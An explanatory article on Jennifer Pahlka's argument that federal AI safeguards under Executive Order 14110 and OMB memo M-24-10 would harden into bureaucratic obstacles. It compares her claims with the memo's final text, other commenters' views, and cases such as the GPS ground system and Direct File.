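# Jennifer Pahlka's critique of the Biden AI executive order's demands on federal agencies

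## Why did Pahlka expect reasonable AI safeguards to become obstacles?

Jennifer Pahlka is an American writer and former official who writes about how governments build, buy and run technology. According to the introduction to her Statecraft interview, *How to actually implement a policy*, she founded the nonprofit Code for America, served as deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration and helped found the United States Digital Service, a federal technology unit. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) is about why government so often fails to deliver what its laws promise. From late 2023, she applied the book's argument to the rules the Biden administration was writing for federal agencies' own use of AI.

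Those rules came in two layers, an executive order and a memo. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it often leaves the detail to a particular office. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Much of it concerned matters outside government, but section 10 covered agencies' own use of AI and gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance. OMB is the White House office that sets binding management rules for agencies, often by memo. It published a draft memo on November 1, 2023 and took comments until December 5, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024,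 the last of the 150 days.

That memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required every agency to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and to follow "minimum practices" when using AI that affects people's rights or safety. But Biden also discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, and OMB made the new officers responsible for removing barriers to responsible use. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the AGORA archive of AI policy lists OMB's memo as defunct.

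Pahlka made her case in three texts. She and five others signed a letter dated November 30, 2023, commenting on the draft memo. It was on the letterhead of the Stanford RegLab (2023), a university group that works with agencies on data science. On January 10, 2024, she testified before the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee, with a written statement titled *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024). Her essay of September 24, 2024, *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), contains the fullest version of her argument.

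Pahlka supported safeguards. She told the senators that the order "strikes a reasonable balance between encouragement and caution", but worried that agencies would apply some of its guidance inappropriately. In the essay she wrote "We need constraints on the use of AI" and described loosening them too far as neither practical nor desirable. She objects to what happens to a requirement after it leaves the White House. She complains that agencies labor under decades of accumulated mandates, but she doesn't count the AI requirements or say how many would be too many in any of the three texts. She also doesn't take a view on how government should regulate companies.

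### How a flexible rule hardens

"Cascade of rigidity" is Pahlka's name for the way a flexible law or order becomes stricter and more literal as it passes down a bureaucracy. Its drafters write in general terms and expect officials to use judgment. Lower offices then issue slightly more specific guidance, which each department, agency, sub-agency, bureau and division turns into its own, even more specific memo. By the lowest level, something the drafters offered as an option may look like a requirement.

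Pahlka writes that even a static website needs approval from several layers of management before it can launch. The team that built it knows which precautions matter, but the managers generally do not. To approve a departure from the full list, they would have to trust people whose work is unfamiliar to them. Compliance officers' jobs amount to "better safe than sorry". If something goes wrong, someone will ask why the team skipped a step, but an official whose caution delays a useful service by a year faces no comparable penalty.

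*Culture eats policy* (2023), an earlier article partly adapted from the book, explains why the penalties fall this way. Pahlka describes public servants as answering to two systems of accountability. Politicians hold them to outcomes, in hearings that can be humiliating, but a legislature cannot fire a civil servant or block a promotion. Inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the agency itself hold them to procedure, and a lapse there, real or perceived, can end a career. So officials follow procedure even when it defeats the program they work for. Pahlka stresses that most of them are neither lazy nor ill-intentioned, and that many follow the rules because they believe in the mission and want to stay in the job.

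When enough people must approve a decision, the result is what Pahlka calls a vetocracy, in which any one of them can refuse a risk and keep the cautious option. This can happen even when every approver is reasonable. To illustrate with an example that isn't hers, suppose twenty people must agree to drop a pointless requirement, and each, deciding independently, has a 95% chance of agreeing. The chance that all twenty agree is only about 36%.

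### Three cases from before AI

Pahlka's plainest example is a cybersecurity law, the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). It gives government teams some 300 security "controls" to choose from. In theory, a competent team picks the ones that suit its system, then implements and tests those. In practice, Pahlka writes, teams routinely have to implement all of them, which adds months and sometimes years and takes time away from testing, on which real security depends. She considers the law fine as written. Her account rests on what technologists in government report. She names no agency or project and gives no figure for how many teams face the whole list, so the account is best read as informed testimony about a common complaint.

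Pahlka traces the GPS case more exactly, following the requirement from one document to the next. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required each agency to have an "Information Technology Architecture", roughly a master plan for its systems. In 1999, a council of chief information officers produced a 434-page plan for the whole government. The phrase "enterprise service bus", which means complex software that passes data between other programs, appears in it five times, always in charts or diagrams of components that could help systems work together. The Defense Department modeled its own architecture on the federal one, and the Air Force modeled another on the Defense Department's. By then people believed the bus was mandatory, and contracting officers put it into Raytheon's contract to write software for the next generation of GPS.

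Matthew Weaver of the US Digital Service, who came in to help, found the team taking data out of a simple standard protocol, recoding it, feeding it through the bus and then reversing the whole process. The data arrived too late for the ground stations' calculations. The engineers knew the bus was a terrible idea, and Weaver pointed out that the guidance only suggested it. But to remove it, dozens of people in dozens of roles would have had to risk their jobs over a technical question they could not judge. It stayed. (Pahlka's account wavers a little on how soft the starting point was: she also writes that the 1999 plan required a "service-oriented architecture" and defined it in terms of the bus.)

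The GPS case is good evidence that a suggestion can turn into a requirement, but it explains much less about why the program failed. Pahlka told the Senate that the misreading had doomed the project and that the software would finally work if the component were removed, whereas the earlier article describes the data problem as one of a few holding the team back. In 2016, the Defense Department blamed an unrealistic schedule, underestimated cybersecurity costs, poor systems engineering by Raytheon and a lack of software expertise in government, according to C4ISRNET's *Raytheon rejects report that $6.2 billion GPS project will be delayed further* (2019). Only the lack of expertise closely resembles her diagnosis. GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019) found that the Air Force had repeatedly set schedules it could not meet and that defect repair had not sped up as planned.

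The Pentagon canceled the ground system on April 17, 2026, when it was ten years behind schedule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation* puts the cost at about $6.27 billion by that January. In testimony quoted in BGR's *US Space Force's Broken OCX GPS Faces Cancellation After 16 Years*, an assistant secretary blamed program management, the contractor's performance and systems engineering on both sides. A mistaken requirement might well count as a systems engineering problem, but nothing in these accounts suggests that deleting one component would have rescued the program.

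Jack Cable's hiring is the best documented of her cases because the team that wanted him wrote its own account. Cable was 17 when he beat some 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws. The Defense Digital Service, which had run the contest, encouraged him to apply for a job. His résumé listed programming tools by name. A human resources specialist with no technical background compared it with a job description that asked for "a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques", saw no connection and rejected him. Hiring him took eight months and about 200 staff hours, according to *Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries* (Brady, Carter and Ellsworth, 2019). At one point a five-page résumé qualified him for a grade that paid less than $16 an hour.

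The case is useful because the rules already allowed the sensible course. The team wrote a memo matching Cable's experience to the official criteria, but the personnel office refused to take it. Yet the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, had told agencies that using outside experts to rate applicants was "entirely appropriate (and encouraged!)". After some of the Pentagon's most senior leaders intervened, the office hired him on his original one-page résumé, without any change to law or regulation. One famous detail is less certain. In Pahlka's account, an official advised Cable to go and sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. In Brady and colleagues' account, the Best Buy line is the team's own joke about a written standard that counts computer sales as qualifying experience.

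### From security controls to AI

When she wrote the essay, Pahlka could cite one incident involving AI itself. As guidance began to circulate in 2023, an official responsible for a healthcare data program told researchers that certain programs submitting data to the agency could not use "algorithms". An algorithm is any step-by-step method of calculation, so the ban would cover ordinary statistics. Pahlka supposes that the official either did not know this or could not tell AI from other software and took the safe course. The mistake did not stand, but she asks readers to imagine it recurring in various forms across government and also affecting old, harmless tools such as the Postal Service's address readers. She does not name the agency or the guidance the official had in mind, and the story is better evidence of general nervousness about AI than of the order's effects.

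Pahlka grew more critical of the Chief AI Officer role over the same year. In the November 2023 letter, she and the other signatories supported the new post but cautioned that its holders would need resources, authority and staff as well as a title. Ten months later she wrote that much of the officers' work was to be "another gate through which procurements must pass" and to draft further guidance for their agencies, which would make them one more step in the cascade. She reasoned that government has outsourced so much of its technology that the people running a program often do not know how its systems work. When asked what they might do with AI, they ask their vendors, so the conversation turns to a new contract, which someone must approve.

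The officers' formal role was broader than gatekeeping. OMB gave them 21 duties on top of those in the order: ten on coordination, seven on managing risk and four on promoting AI, including the removal of barriers. One of the risk duties was to waive requirements for individual applications, which looks like a way to keep the rules from being too rigid. But the signatories of the Stanford RegLab letter had already doubted that officials would use it, because granting a waiver "may carry a risk of scrutiny or sanctions". That reluctance would recreate the veto problem, with a named officer holding the veto. Pahlka wrote four months after the deadline for appointing the officers and cites no survey of what they were doing, so her remark about gates is an impression, though an informed one.

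Nicholas Bagley, a University of Michigan law professor whom Pahlka cites with admiration, makes a related argument. He thinks anxiety that government might do bad things produces inflexible procedures that stop it from doing good ones, and he calls this the "procedure fetish". He applied the idea to the draft memo in a January 2024 post on the blog Notice & Comment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government Services*. He thought the rules as drafted were far too broad, which implies that narrower rules would fix much of the problem. Pahlka signed a letter asking for narrower rules, but she expects less from redrafting, which she likens in the essay to fiddling with dials. She thinks a sound rule can still go wrong as it passes down through the bureaucracy.

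### How much the cases can bear

Pahlka's three stories show that the cascade happens and that permissive wording at the top did not prevent it in those cases. They cannot show that it is "the predominant dynamic" in government, as she claims, since she chose them because they went wrong. They leave out the times when an official used discretion and nothing memorable followed, as well as the benefits of caution. A security control that prevents a breach produces no anecdote, so a collection of horror stories will always make safeguards look worse than they are.

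Hiring is the only area where Pahlka gives figures that suggest how common such practices are. She told the Senate that 90 percent of open, competitive federal job announcements relied solely on a résumé review by a personnel generalist and applicants' ratings of themselves, and that half of all hiring actions failed. The law does not require this rigid method. The US Digital Service and the Office of Personnel Management had piloted an alternative in which subject experts assess candidates. Pahlka reports that it worked dramatically better, but that agencies were not rushing to adopt it. The percentages do not establish whether the reason was fear of blame, habit, or the time required of experts.

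Pahlka was forecasting how agencies would apply the AI safeguards. Her theory is somewhat loose, since she counts both overly literal and overly broad readings of guidance as rigidity, but it does predict that guidance loses flexibility as it moves down the bureaucracy. OMB had given each agency that used AI or expected to use it 180 days to publish a plan for complying with its memo. The deadline fell on September 24, 2024, the day her essay came out, so she was writing before most of the relevant documents existed. Evidence against her forecast would include agency rules that kept OMB's exceptions intact, Chief AI Officers who granted waivers freely where the risk was low, and AI projects that stalled for lack of money or data, with no safeguard in the way.

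Agencies might also disregard the rules. The Stanford RegLab letter cites the group's earlier work, which found that agencies had carried out previous AI orders inconsistently. Such neglect is a different failure from following rules too literally, though both may result from having too few people who understand the technology.

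## Which requirements did she object to, and what did OMB change?

Pahlka and her five co-signers commented on a draft of the memo, and OMB rewrote several of the passages they criticized before the memo took effect. Some of her later complaints apply more to the draft than to the final text.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the order behind the memo placed over 100 requirements on federal agencies. But what a team had to do before launching a particular tool depended mainly on the memo.

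### How the final memo worked

OMB applied its strictest requirements only to two kinds of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity, and that decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to check every current or planned use against both definitions.

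OMB also listed 28 purposes, 14 under each heading, and presumed that AI used for them met the definition. They included controlling the safety functions of dams, diagnosing patients, screening tenants and detecting fraud in government services.

Nine minimum practices applied to both kinds. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering its benefits, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions, and have the results reviewed by an office that had not helped develop the system. After that, the agency had to monitor the system, reassess its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train the operators, keep humans overseeing the most consequential decisions, and describe the system publicly in plain language.

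Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. They had to look for discrimination and mitigate it, and consult the communities affected. While the system was running, they had to keep monitoring it for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions, give them a way to ask a human to reconsider and, where practicable, let them opt out in favor of a human. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. The memo did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the practices.

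Most agencies also had to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, marking those that affected rights or safety, and renew their compliance plans every two years until 2036. The largest agencies had to publish an AI strategy within a year as well.

An agency could avoid or delay the practices in three ways. Its Chief AI Officer could determine that a system on the presumed list did not meet the definition. The officer could also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Either decision required a written risk assessment of the specific system, although one assessment could cover nearly identical systems. The officer could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. The agency had to publish a summary with the reasons. Finally, OMB could grant a nonrenewable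 extension of up to one year if the agency applied before October 15, 2024.

### The joint letter's objections

Pahlka's co-signers on the Stanford RegLab letter included Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs the RegLab, and Gerald Ray, a former appeals judge at the Social Security Administration. The signers supported much of OMB's draft, especially testing in real conditions. They objected mainly that its definition of rights-impacting AI could "swallow up most applications of AI". Read broadly, the definition might cover campsite permits, some 40,000 grant applications a year at the National Science Foundation and more than 600,000 patent applications.

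It also applied regardless of what the AI was doing. The Social Security Administration might use AI to digitize documents, search a file, decide the order in which judges take cases, or check a draft ruling for mistakes. In each case a human still decides the claim. The signatories saw little sense in treating all these uses like a system that rules on eligibility. They cited *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 Supreme Court case that held that the procedure a person is owed depends partly on the risk of error and the cost of extra safeguards.

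They proposed new wording for several passages, and OMB ended up close to some of it.

| Passage | Draft, November 2023 | Letter's proposal | Final, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in a rights-impacting decision | "a basis" | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Influence needed for the presumption | "control or meaningfully influence" | "control or substantially influence" | "control or significantly influence" |
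| Public services on the presumed list | "government benefits or services" | "significant government benefits or services", or a narrower definition | "critical government resources or services" |
| Negative feedback | Agencies "must consider not deploying the AI" | Agencies consider what it implies for design and deployment | Agencies should drop AI they find "would cause more harm than good" |
| Disparities an agency cannot mitigate | Do not use the tool | Do not use it unless it reduces existing disparities | Stop using it for decisions if the risk is unlawful discrimination |

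The first change, from "a basis" to "a principal basis," matters most. Almost anything in a case file can be a basis for a decision, but a document scanner is unlikely to be a principal one. The third change was partly a correction, since the draft definition already included the word "critical" when describing services and only the presumed list left it out.

But OMB kept the presumption, which uses a looser test than the definition does. A tool that flags errors in draft disability rulings might "significantly influence" outcomes without being a principal basis for any of them. The practices would then apply to the tool until the Chief AI Officer formally exempted it. The signatories had objected to exactly this arrangement, in which an official must act to exempt a harmless tool. And while OMB narrowed its definitions, it expanded the lists of purposes covered by the presumption from 22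 to 28.

The letter's influence on OMB's changes is uncertain because OMB received 208 submissions and did not name the commenters it was answering. It wrote only that "some" had found the definitions broad enough to cover innocuous uses. OMB rejected a request to sort AI into high, limited and low risk, as the European Union does, because it considered its own approach more streamlined. It also rejected an exhaustive list of covered uses, because no list could anticipate everything the government does. Pahlka's group had asked for neither, though risk tiers would have served its aim of matching procedure to risk.

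The signatories got most of what they wanted on opt-outs and appeals. They argued that people could not sensibly opt out of software embedded deep in an agency's process, and that a separate "AI appeal" would duplicate the appeals that benefit programs already have. They also argued that agencies could find systematic errors more reliably by comparing a sample of AI-assisted decisions with unassisted ones than by relying on individual appeals. The draft had already limited opt-outs to cases where they were practicable. In the final memo, OMB exempted AI used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime, and let officers waive the opt-out if it would cause undue hardship. It also told agencies that they could use their existing appeals. The draft had strongly encouraged agencies to explain decisions involving AI, but the final memo required only the explanations that agencies already had to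 give.

OMB gave the signatories only part of what they wanted on consultation. They valued it but wanted agencies to fit it to the tool. They said outsiders can help improve a public chatbot, have little to say about a scanner, and should not help design a system for catching tax cheats. OMB agreed that agencies need not consult the targets of an investigation, but it removed the words "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult. A footnote in the draft had assured agencies that they need not choose a consultation format requiring clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that makes agencies seek OMB's approval for many surveys of the public. The signatories asked for firmer guidance, but in the final memo OMB merely encouraged agencies to ask it whether they needed clearance.

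### Compared with what?

The objection about disparities applies well beyond this memo. The draft required an agency to give up a tool if it performed significantly differently across demographic groups and the agency could not adequately mitigate the difference. But the human decisions the tool replaced might be worse, so an agency could end up rejecting a tool that halved an existing disparity because some disparity remained. The signatories wanted agencies to compare the tool with current practice.

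OMB did not adopt that comparison as a general rule, but it did limit the mandatory stop to cases of unlawful discrimination. It used similar reasoning in one provision, which let an officer waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair.

The Stanford RegLab signatories misstated the evidence on human error when they wrote in the letter that human decisions on eligibility for food benefits "exhibit errors 44% of the time". The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2023) gives a national rate of 44.12 percent for fiscal 2022, but that rate covers only cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended benefits. According to the agency, even a correct decision counts as an error if the notice was unclear or late, or if the state mishandled a procedural step.

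So the share of decisions that were wrong in substance could be much smaller. For households that did receive benefits, USDA (2023) reported a payment error rate of 11.54 percent for the same year, most of it overpayment. This still-high rate supports the signatories' general point that the status quo is not a gold standard. But neither rate compares demographic groups, which their proposed test would require.

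Many agencies would have trouble making that comparison. The Stanford RegLab letter cites a finding by Arushi Gupta, Ho and colleagues that 21 of 25 agencies reported serious data problems with equity assessments under an earlier Biden order. Many agencies lack access to demographic data on the people they serve, which makes it equally hard to test an AI tool for disparities and to measure disparities in the decisions it would replace. Commenters asked OMB to ease the paperwork and privacy rules that make this data hard to obtain. OMB replied that this was beyond the memo's scope and said it had refocused the requirements on data that agencies could readily access. It still required agencies to test rights-impacting AI for significant disparities.

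### Why civil-rights groups wanted the opposite

Other commenters thought the draft left agencies too much room. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 240 organizations. Its *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023), signed by dozens of groups including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), urged OMB not to dilute the practices. The signers pointed to documented harms in housing, credit, employment, health care and public benefits, where algorithms may use discriminatory data and produce decisions without explanation. They argued that people who already face discrimination are more likely to suffer such harms and often lack the means to fight them. They also thought the notice and remedy provisions fell short of what the Constitution requires for benefit decisions.

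The American Civil Liberties Union was concerned mainly with policing and immigration. ACLU (2023) cites at least six Black people whom police wrongly arrested after faulty face-recognition matches. Those arrests are evidence of the harm the technology can do, but the memo did not bind local police. The ACLU also gives a federal example. Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a risk-scoring algorithm to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. The ACLU quotes research that the tool, meant to encourage alternatives to detention, became a way of imposing detention in nearly all cases. An independent review and a working appeals process might have caught that. Even critics of the draft acknowledge the danger. In The Hill's *Runaway bureaucracy could make common uses of AI worse, even mail delivery*, Ho and Bagley recall that broken computer code in Michigan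 led to false fraud accusations against 34,000 people claiming unemployment benefits.

The two camps disagreed most sharply over waivers. The ACLU wanted OMB to limit officials' discretion to grant them. The Leadership Conference wanted each waiver to expire, be open to appeal to another senior official, and be reported publicly. Pahlka's group feared that officials would grant too few. OMB sided mainly with the civil-rights groups, adding the annual certification and the published summaries to address concerns about excessive discretion. Those additions make abuse easier to spot, but they also increase the scrutiny that Pahlka's group expected to deter officials from granting waivers.

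OMB also rejected some of the civil-rights groups' requests. It declined to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, and it kept the exemption for national security systems.

### Would the rules have reached the mail?

The best-known example in this dispute is the machines the Postal Service has used to read addresses since 1965. In January 2024, Ho and Bagley warned in The Hill that, on a literal reading of the draft, the Postal Service might have to assess the machines' impact, consult affected groups, set up appeals and let people opt out. They knew this sounded absurd and offered it as proof that the rules were too broad.

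A modern machine that reads handwriting, trained on handwriting samples, would count as AI under both versions, since OMB refused to exempt simple systems. It is debatable whether it would have triggered the practices under the draft. The presumption covered decisions about "access to, eligibility for, or revocation of government benefits or services". Ho and Bagley quote only "government services", which makes the presumption sound broader than it was. Sending a letter to one address instead of another is not obviously a decision about access, but mail delivery is a government service, and a machine that rejects an item for lack of postage comes closer to controlling access. Because the threshold was "a basis", a cautious lawyer could have concluded that the practices applied.

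The postal opt-out was never likely, because the draft required opt-outs only where practicable. The draft's appeal provision had no such qualification, so the warning about appeals was fairer.

The example is much weaker under the final memo. The machine's reading may well be the principal basis for deciding where an envelope goes, but routing one envelope rarely has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's access to a critical service. The most natural reading of the definition excludes ordinary mail sorting. If an official thought otherwise, the Chief AI Officer could issue a determination, and opt-outs and appeals were now both required only where practicable.

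It is unclear whether the memo bound the Postal Service. OMB took its definition of "agency" from a statute that covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and the law that created the Postal Service calls it an independent establishment of that branch. But Congress exempted the Postal Service from many laws that govern other agencies, and OMB did not mention it in the memo. Ho and Bagley assume that the rules applied.

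### The 2024 essay and the final text

Pahlka used the envelope example again in September 2024, six months after OMB published the final memo, writing that the White House guidance "seems to require" opt-outs and appeals for machine-read addresses. By then, that was a strained reading. She also attributed the consultation, equity studies, appeals and opt-outs to the executive order. The order directed OMB to set minimum practices, but the detailed requirements, with their thresholds and exceptions, were in the memo.

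Pahlka writes that rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, that consulting the public about AI would probably take longer, and that such a delay would be "a death sentence" for the technology. She took the four-year figure from the joint letter, where it is more qualified. The Stanford RegLab signatories cite GAO's average of about four years for 16 major rules chosen as case studies, a figure GAO based on "limited information". They add in a footnote that other researchers put most rules at one to two years. Both estimates measure the time needed to complete a whole regulation, not just the consultation.

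OMB did not require agencies to write a regulation before using AI. Its final memo listed ways to consult the public, including watching people use the system, handing out a feedback form, surveying customers after a transaction and holding a listening session. The draft had offered much the same choices. OMB itself consulted the public on the draft and still issued the final memo in under five months.

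Pahlka acknowledges that OMB changed the requirement on negative feedback, making clear that agencies would weigh criticism and that it would not automatically end a project. She replies that "in a highly risk averse culture, the threat of a vetocracy remains real", and cites the GPS contract. Her concern follows from her theory, since an official afraid of blame could insist on every consultation method on OMB's list or treat one angry comment as decisive. But she does not offer a case of an agency abandoning a sound AI tool because someone complained, which she would need to show that the threat was real.

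## What did she propose instead of more rules?

Pahlka told the Senate that agencies could cause the harms cautious people fear even under heavy constraints, and could miss the benefits optimists expect even if they rushed into AI. She thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether agencies had enough competent people with the authority to use their judgment. In the essay, she compares the debate over how strict rules should be to obsessing over a car's safety features while neglecting driver education and licensing.

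Pahlka supports constraints and sees room for both rules and training, but she objects to how much of the attention goes to rules. She doesn't estimate how much better-trained officials would improve safety, and evidence on that is still thin. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, which draws lessons from AI training for 250,000 public servants, reports encouraging gains in confidence but leaves open whether the training changes everyday work.

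Pahlka wants to build "state capacity", a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. That means getting more of the right people and reducing the burdens on them, since new recruits achieve little if procedure takes up their time. Jez Humble, for example, a software expert who has worked at start-ups and Google, joined the federal technology team 18F, but Pahlka says he spent most of his time in government on bureaucratic battles.

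Pahlka calls her general approach "enablement". A congressional office once asked her how to force an agency to perform better. She suggested the staff ask what was keeping the agency from delivering and which constraints Congress could remove. The agency had almost no flexibility over its money, because slow budget processes fixed its spending on each project far in advance. She proposed a working capital fund, a pool of money that an agency can carry from year to year and spend as needs change, and the staffers agreed. She presents this as a small first step. She doesn't name the agency or say whether it got the fund.

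### Hiring people who can use AI

Pahlka wanted Congress to help the Office of Personnel Management expand its pilot of having subject experts assess candidates. Under the usual method, applicants learn to paste the job description into their résumés and rate themselves "master" of every skill. A personnel generalist can't easily tell who is bluffing, but a data scientist interviewing another data scientist usually can. She also wanted several agencies to be able to hire from the same group of assessed candidates.

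The Biden administration announced an AI hiring surge alongside the order. The personnel office gave agencies "direct hire authority" for several kinds of AI job, which let them skip some of the usual steps. But that authority did not allow pooling, so agencies would have to run a separate process for each opening. Pahlka told the senators that technology leaders eager to serve were waiting nine months or longer.

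Pahlka thought the government did not need to match AI companies' salaries. Those companies pay the most for people who build and train models, but agencies mostly need people who can apply existing ones. Service designers, product managers and data engineers can do much of that work.

By September 2024 Pahlka thought the surge was falling short, and she blamed much of this on a lack of demand from agencies. Those that relied on vendors for ideas about AI signed contracts instead of hiring people. To show how little an agency may know about its own systems, she cites California's unemployment agency, where she worked in 2020. A colleague told her that none of its 5,000 people understood how all its computer systems fitted together. Many did understand the request for proposals for a replacement, which the agency had been working on for eleven years.

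Pahlka proposed giving priority to "AI-enabling" jobs, such as improving data or managing a product, because people in those jobs could spot where AI would help. Her account is plausible, but she gives no hiring target or total for the surge. She also doesn't separate weak demand from the slow hiring she had described in January.

### Funding, contracts and data

Pahlka prefers that government fund software as a "product", with a small permanent team that studies users' problems, tests the riskiest parts early, adds staff slowly and keeps improving the software after launch. Contractors still help, but government employees set the direction. Government usually funds software as a project instead. Officials write the requirements, choose a contractor and pay for a short period of intensive development, after which most of the team leaves and the agency has a smaller budget for maintenance.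 When the law changes or the system ages, the agency has to ask for another large sum.

She argued that steady funding costs less in the long run, though she illustrated this with charts that she described as fictional. Agencies cannot switch to it alone, because Congress controls the money. The switch would also make oversight harder, because legislators can judge a project with a price and an end date more easily than a team whose work is ongoing.

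Buying works badly for similar reasons. When Humble tried to buy cloud computing, which lets customers pay for what they use, the contracting officer insisted on a fixed quantity, explaining that when government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got the service, but on worse terms than private companies get. Pahlka wanted agencies to buy "capabilities" that they can adjust and keep testing. She overstated the case when she told senators that AI systems are "literally learning all the time", since most models then in use changed only when a developer updated them. But agencies do need to test an AI system after buying it, because it can perform very differently at a new hospital than at the one whose data trained it.

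Pahlka wanted firmer rules on data. Some agencies lack rights to data that their vendors hold, and others formally have the rights but must pay charges they haven't budgeted for to use them. She endorsed OMB's instruction that agencies secure sufficient data rights in their contracts, and she wanted government to set "the rules of the road" for vendors.

### Using AI to shorten the rulebook

Pahlka wanted AI to suggest much simpler rules, which Congress would then debate and enact. While working on California's unemployment insurance, she encountered nearly 10,000 pages of regulations and a claims processor who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. AI could help staff navigate the regulations, but Pahlka called that solution "very dangerous in the long term" because the rules could grow so complex that only machines understood them.

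Researchers have since tried part of this. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a scan of 500 million words of state law for reporting requirements, many of them outdated. Daniel Ho, who signed the 2023 letter with Pahlka, worked on it. The team drafted a model statute under which reporting duties would expire automatically, and California is using the data to replace some paper reports with digital dashboards, according to Ho. Cutting unread reports is much easier, though, than deciding whether to keep a check that delays payments but also prevents fraud.

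In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports another worry raised by the Trump administration's deregulation drive, that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Pahlka's plan partly avoids this by leaving the decision to elected legislators. But much of the clutter she describes is regulations and memos, which agencies can often rewrite without a new law.

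### Direct File and the student-aid form

Neither of the programs in Pahlka's main comparison used AI, as far as she knew. One was Direct File, a free online tax-filing tool that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) piloted in 2024. In a survey, 90% of responding users rated their experience excellent or above average, and 86% said it had increased their trust in the IRS. The other was a new student-aid form, whose launch the Education Department botched around the same time. The department lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income from students' undocumented parents, and found them too late for some schools to make aid offers on schedule.

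Pahlka attributes the difference to capacity. The IRS assembled an internal team that built, tested and revised quickly. The student-aid office concentrated on loan policy and relied on rigid contracts, although it had the flexibility to do otherwise. In an account from Harvard Kennedy School, Mina Hsiang of the US Digital Service describes how the Direct File team tested its wording repeatedly with users and then took the approved version to tax lawyers.

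But the programs were too different for the comparison to prove much. Direct File was a voluntary pilot that handled just over 140,000 returns in its first year, and people who disliked the look of it could file another way and never be surveyed. Congress had ordered the student-aid overhaul in 2020, as GAO's *Botched FAFSA Rollout Leaves Uncertainty* explains, and the form had to serve millions of applicants. At first it was available for less than an hour a day, and the department identified more than 40 technical problems, according to Higher Ed Dive. GAO's *Preliminary Results Show Strong Leadership Needed* (2024) emphasized leadership, which overlaps with Pahlka's explanation but doesn't confirm it. She could fairly reply that starting small was part of the IRS team's skill, but the Education Department had less freedom to start small.

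The student-aid form's recovery is somewhat better evidence, because it compares one program before and after a change. In the Department of Education's *Getting Government Technology Right*, an official credits in-house experts, a product model and more flexible contracts. By September 2025, over 14 million students had submitted the 2025–26 form, up more than 11% from a year earlier. But the earlier year was the botched one, and troubled systems often improve as their builders fix the faults. GAO's *Gaps in Federal Student Aid Contract Oversight and System Testing* (2025) still found serious weaknesses. The department accused GAO of favoring requirements written years in advance, and Pahlka (2025) took the department's side in her newsletter, *Eating Policy*, under the headline "GAO gets schooled by the Department of Education".

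Direct File grew before the IRS closed it. Users in 25 states filed 296,531 accepted returns through it in 2025, and an internal IRS review obtained by a former taxpayer advocate recorded uniformly positive ratings, according to Thomson Reuters' *Most Direct File users had positive experience this tax season* (2025). IBFD's *US Treasury Ends Direct File Among States, Restoring Prior Free File Option* reports that the Treasury put the cost at $41 million, or $138 a return, and cited low participation. The tool handled about 0.2% of all returns. The cost per return might well have fallen with wider use, since much of the cost of software is fixed. In November 2025 the IRS told the participating states that Direct File would not be available in 2026 and had no future launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Direct File won’t happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025). Moynihan's *Time to Resurrect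 Direct File?* (2026) still called for its return.

Don Moynihan, who studies public administration, thinks the closure of Direct File shows that capacity depends on political will. In *Direct File Deserved to Die*, Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the IRS exceeded its authority. He points out that Congress had provided $15 million to study such a tool, and the IRS built one. If he is right, Pahlka's example of enablement is also an example of the discretion her critics fear.

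### Can agencies be trusted with more discretion?

Building capacity takes years, while a faulty system can cut off someone's benefits on its first day. Pahlka responds that delay harms people too. She told the Senate that one in six decisions on eligibility for food benefits was already wrong in substance and that many other applicants were stuck in backlogs. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025), she recommends testing services on a small scale so that early failures hurt few people. That is sensible for a new service, but she doesn't say which safeguards an agency should keep while it is still short of competent staff. Such an agency is the most likely both to need firm rules and to apply them badly.

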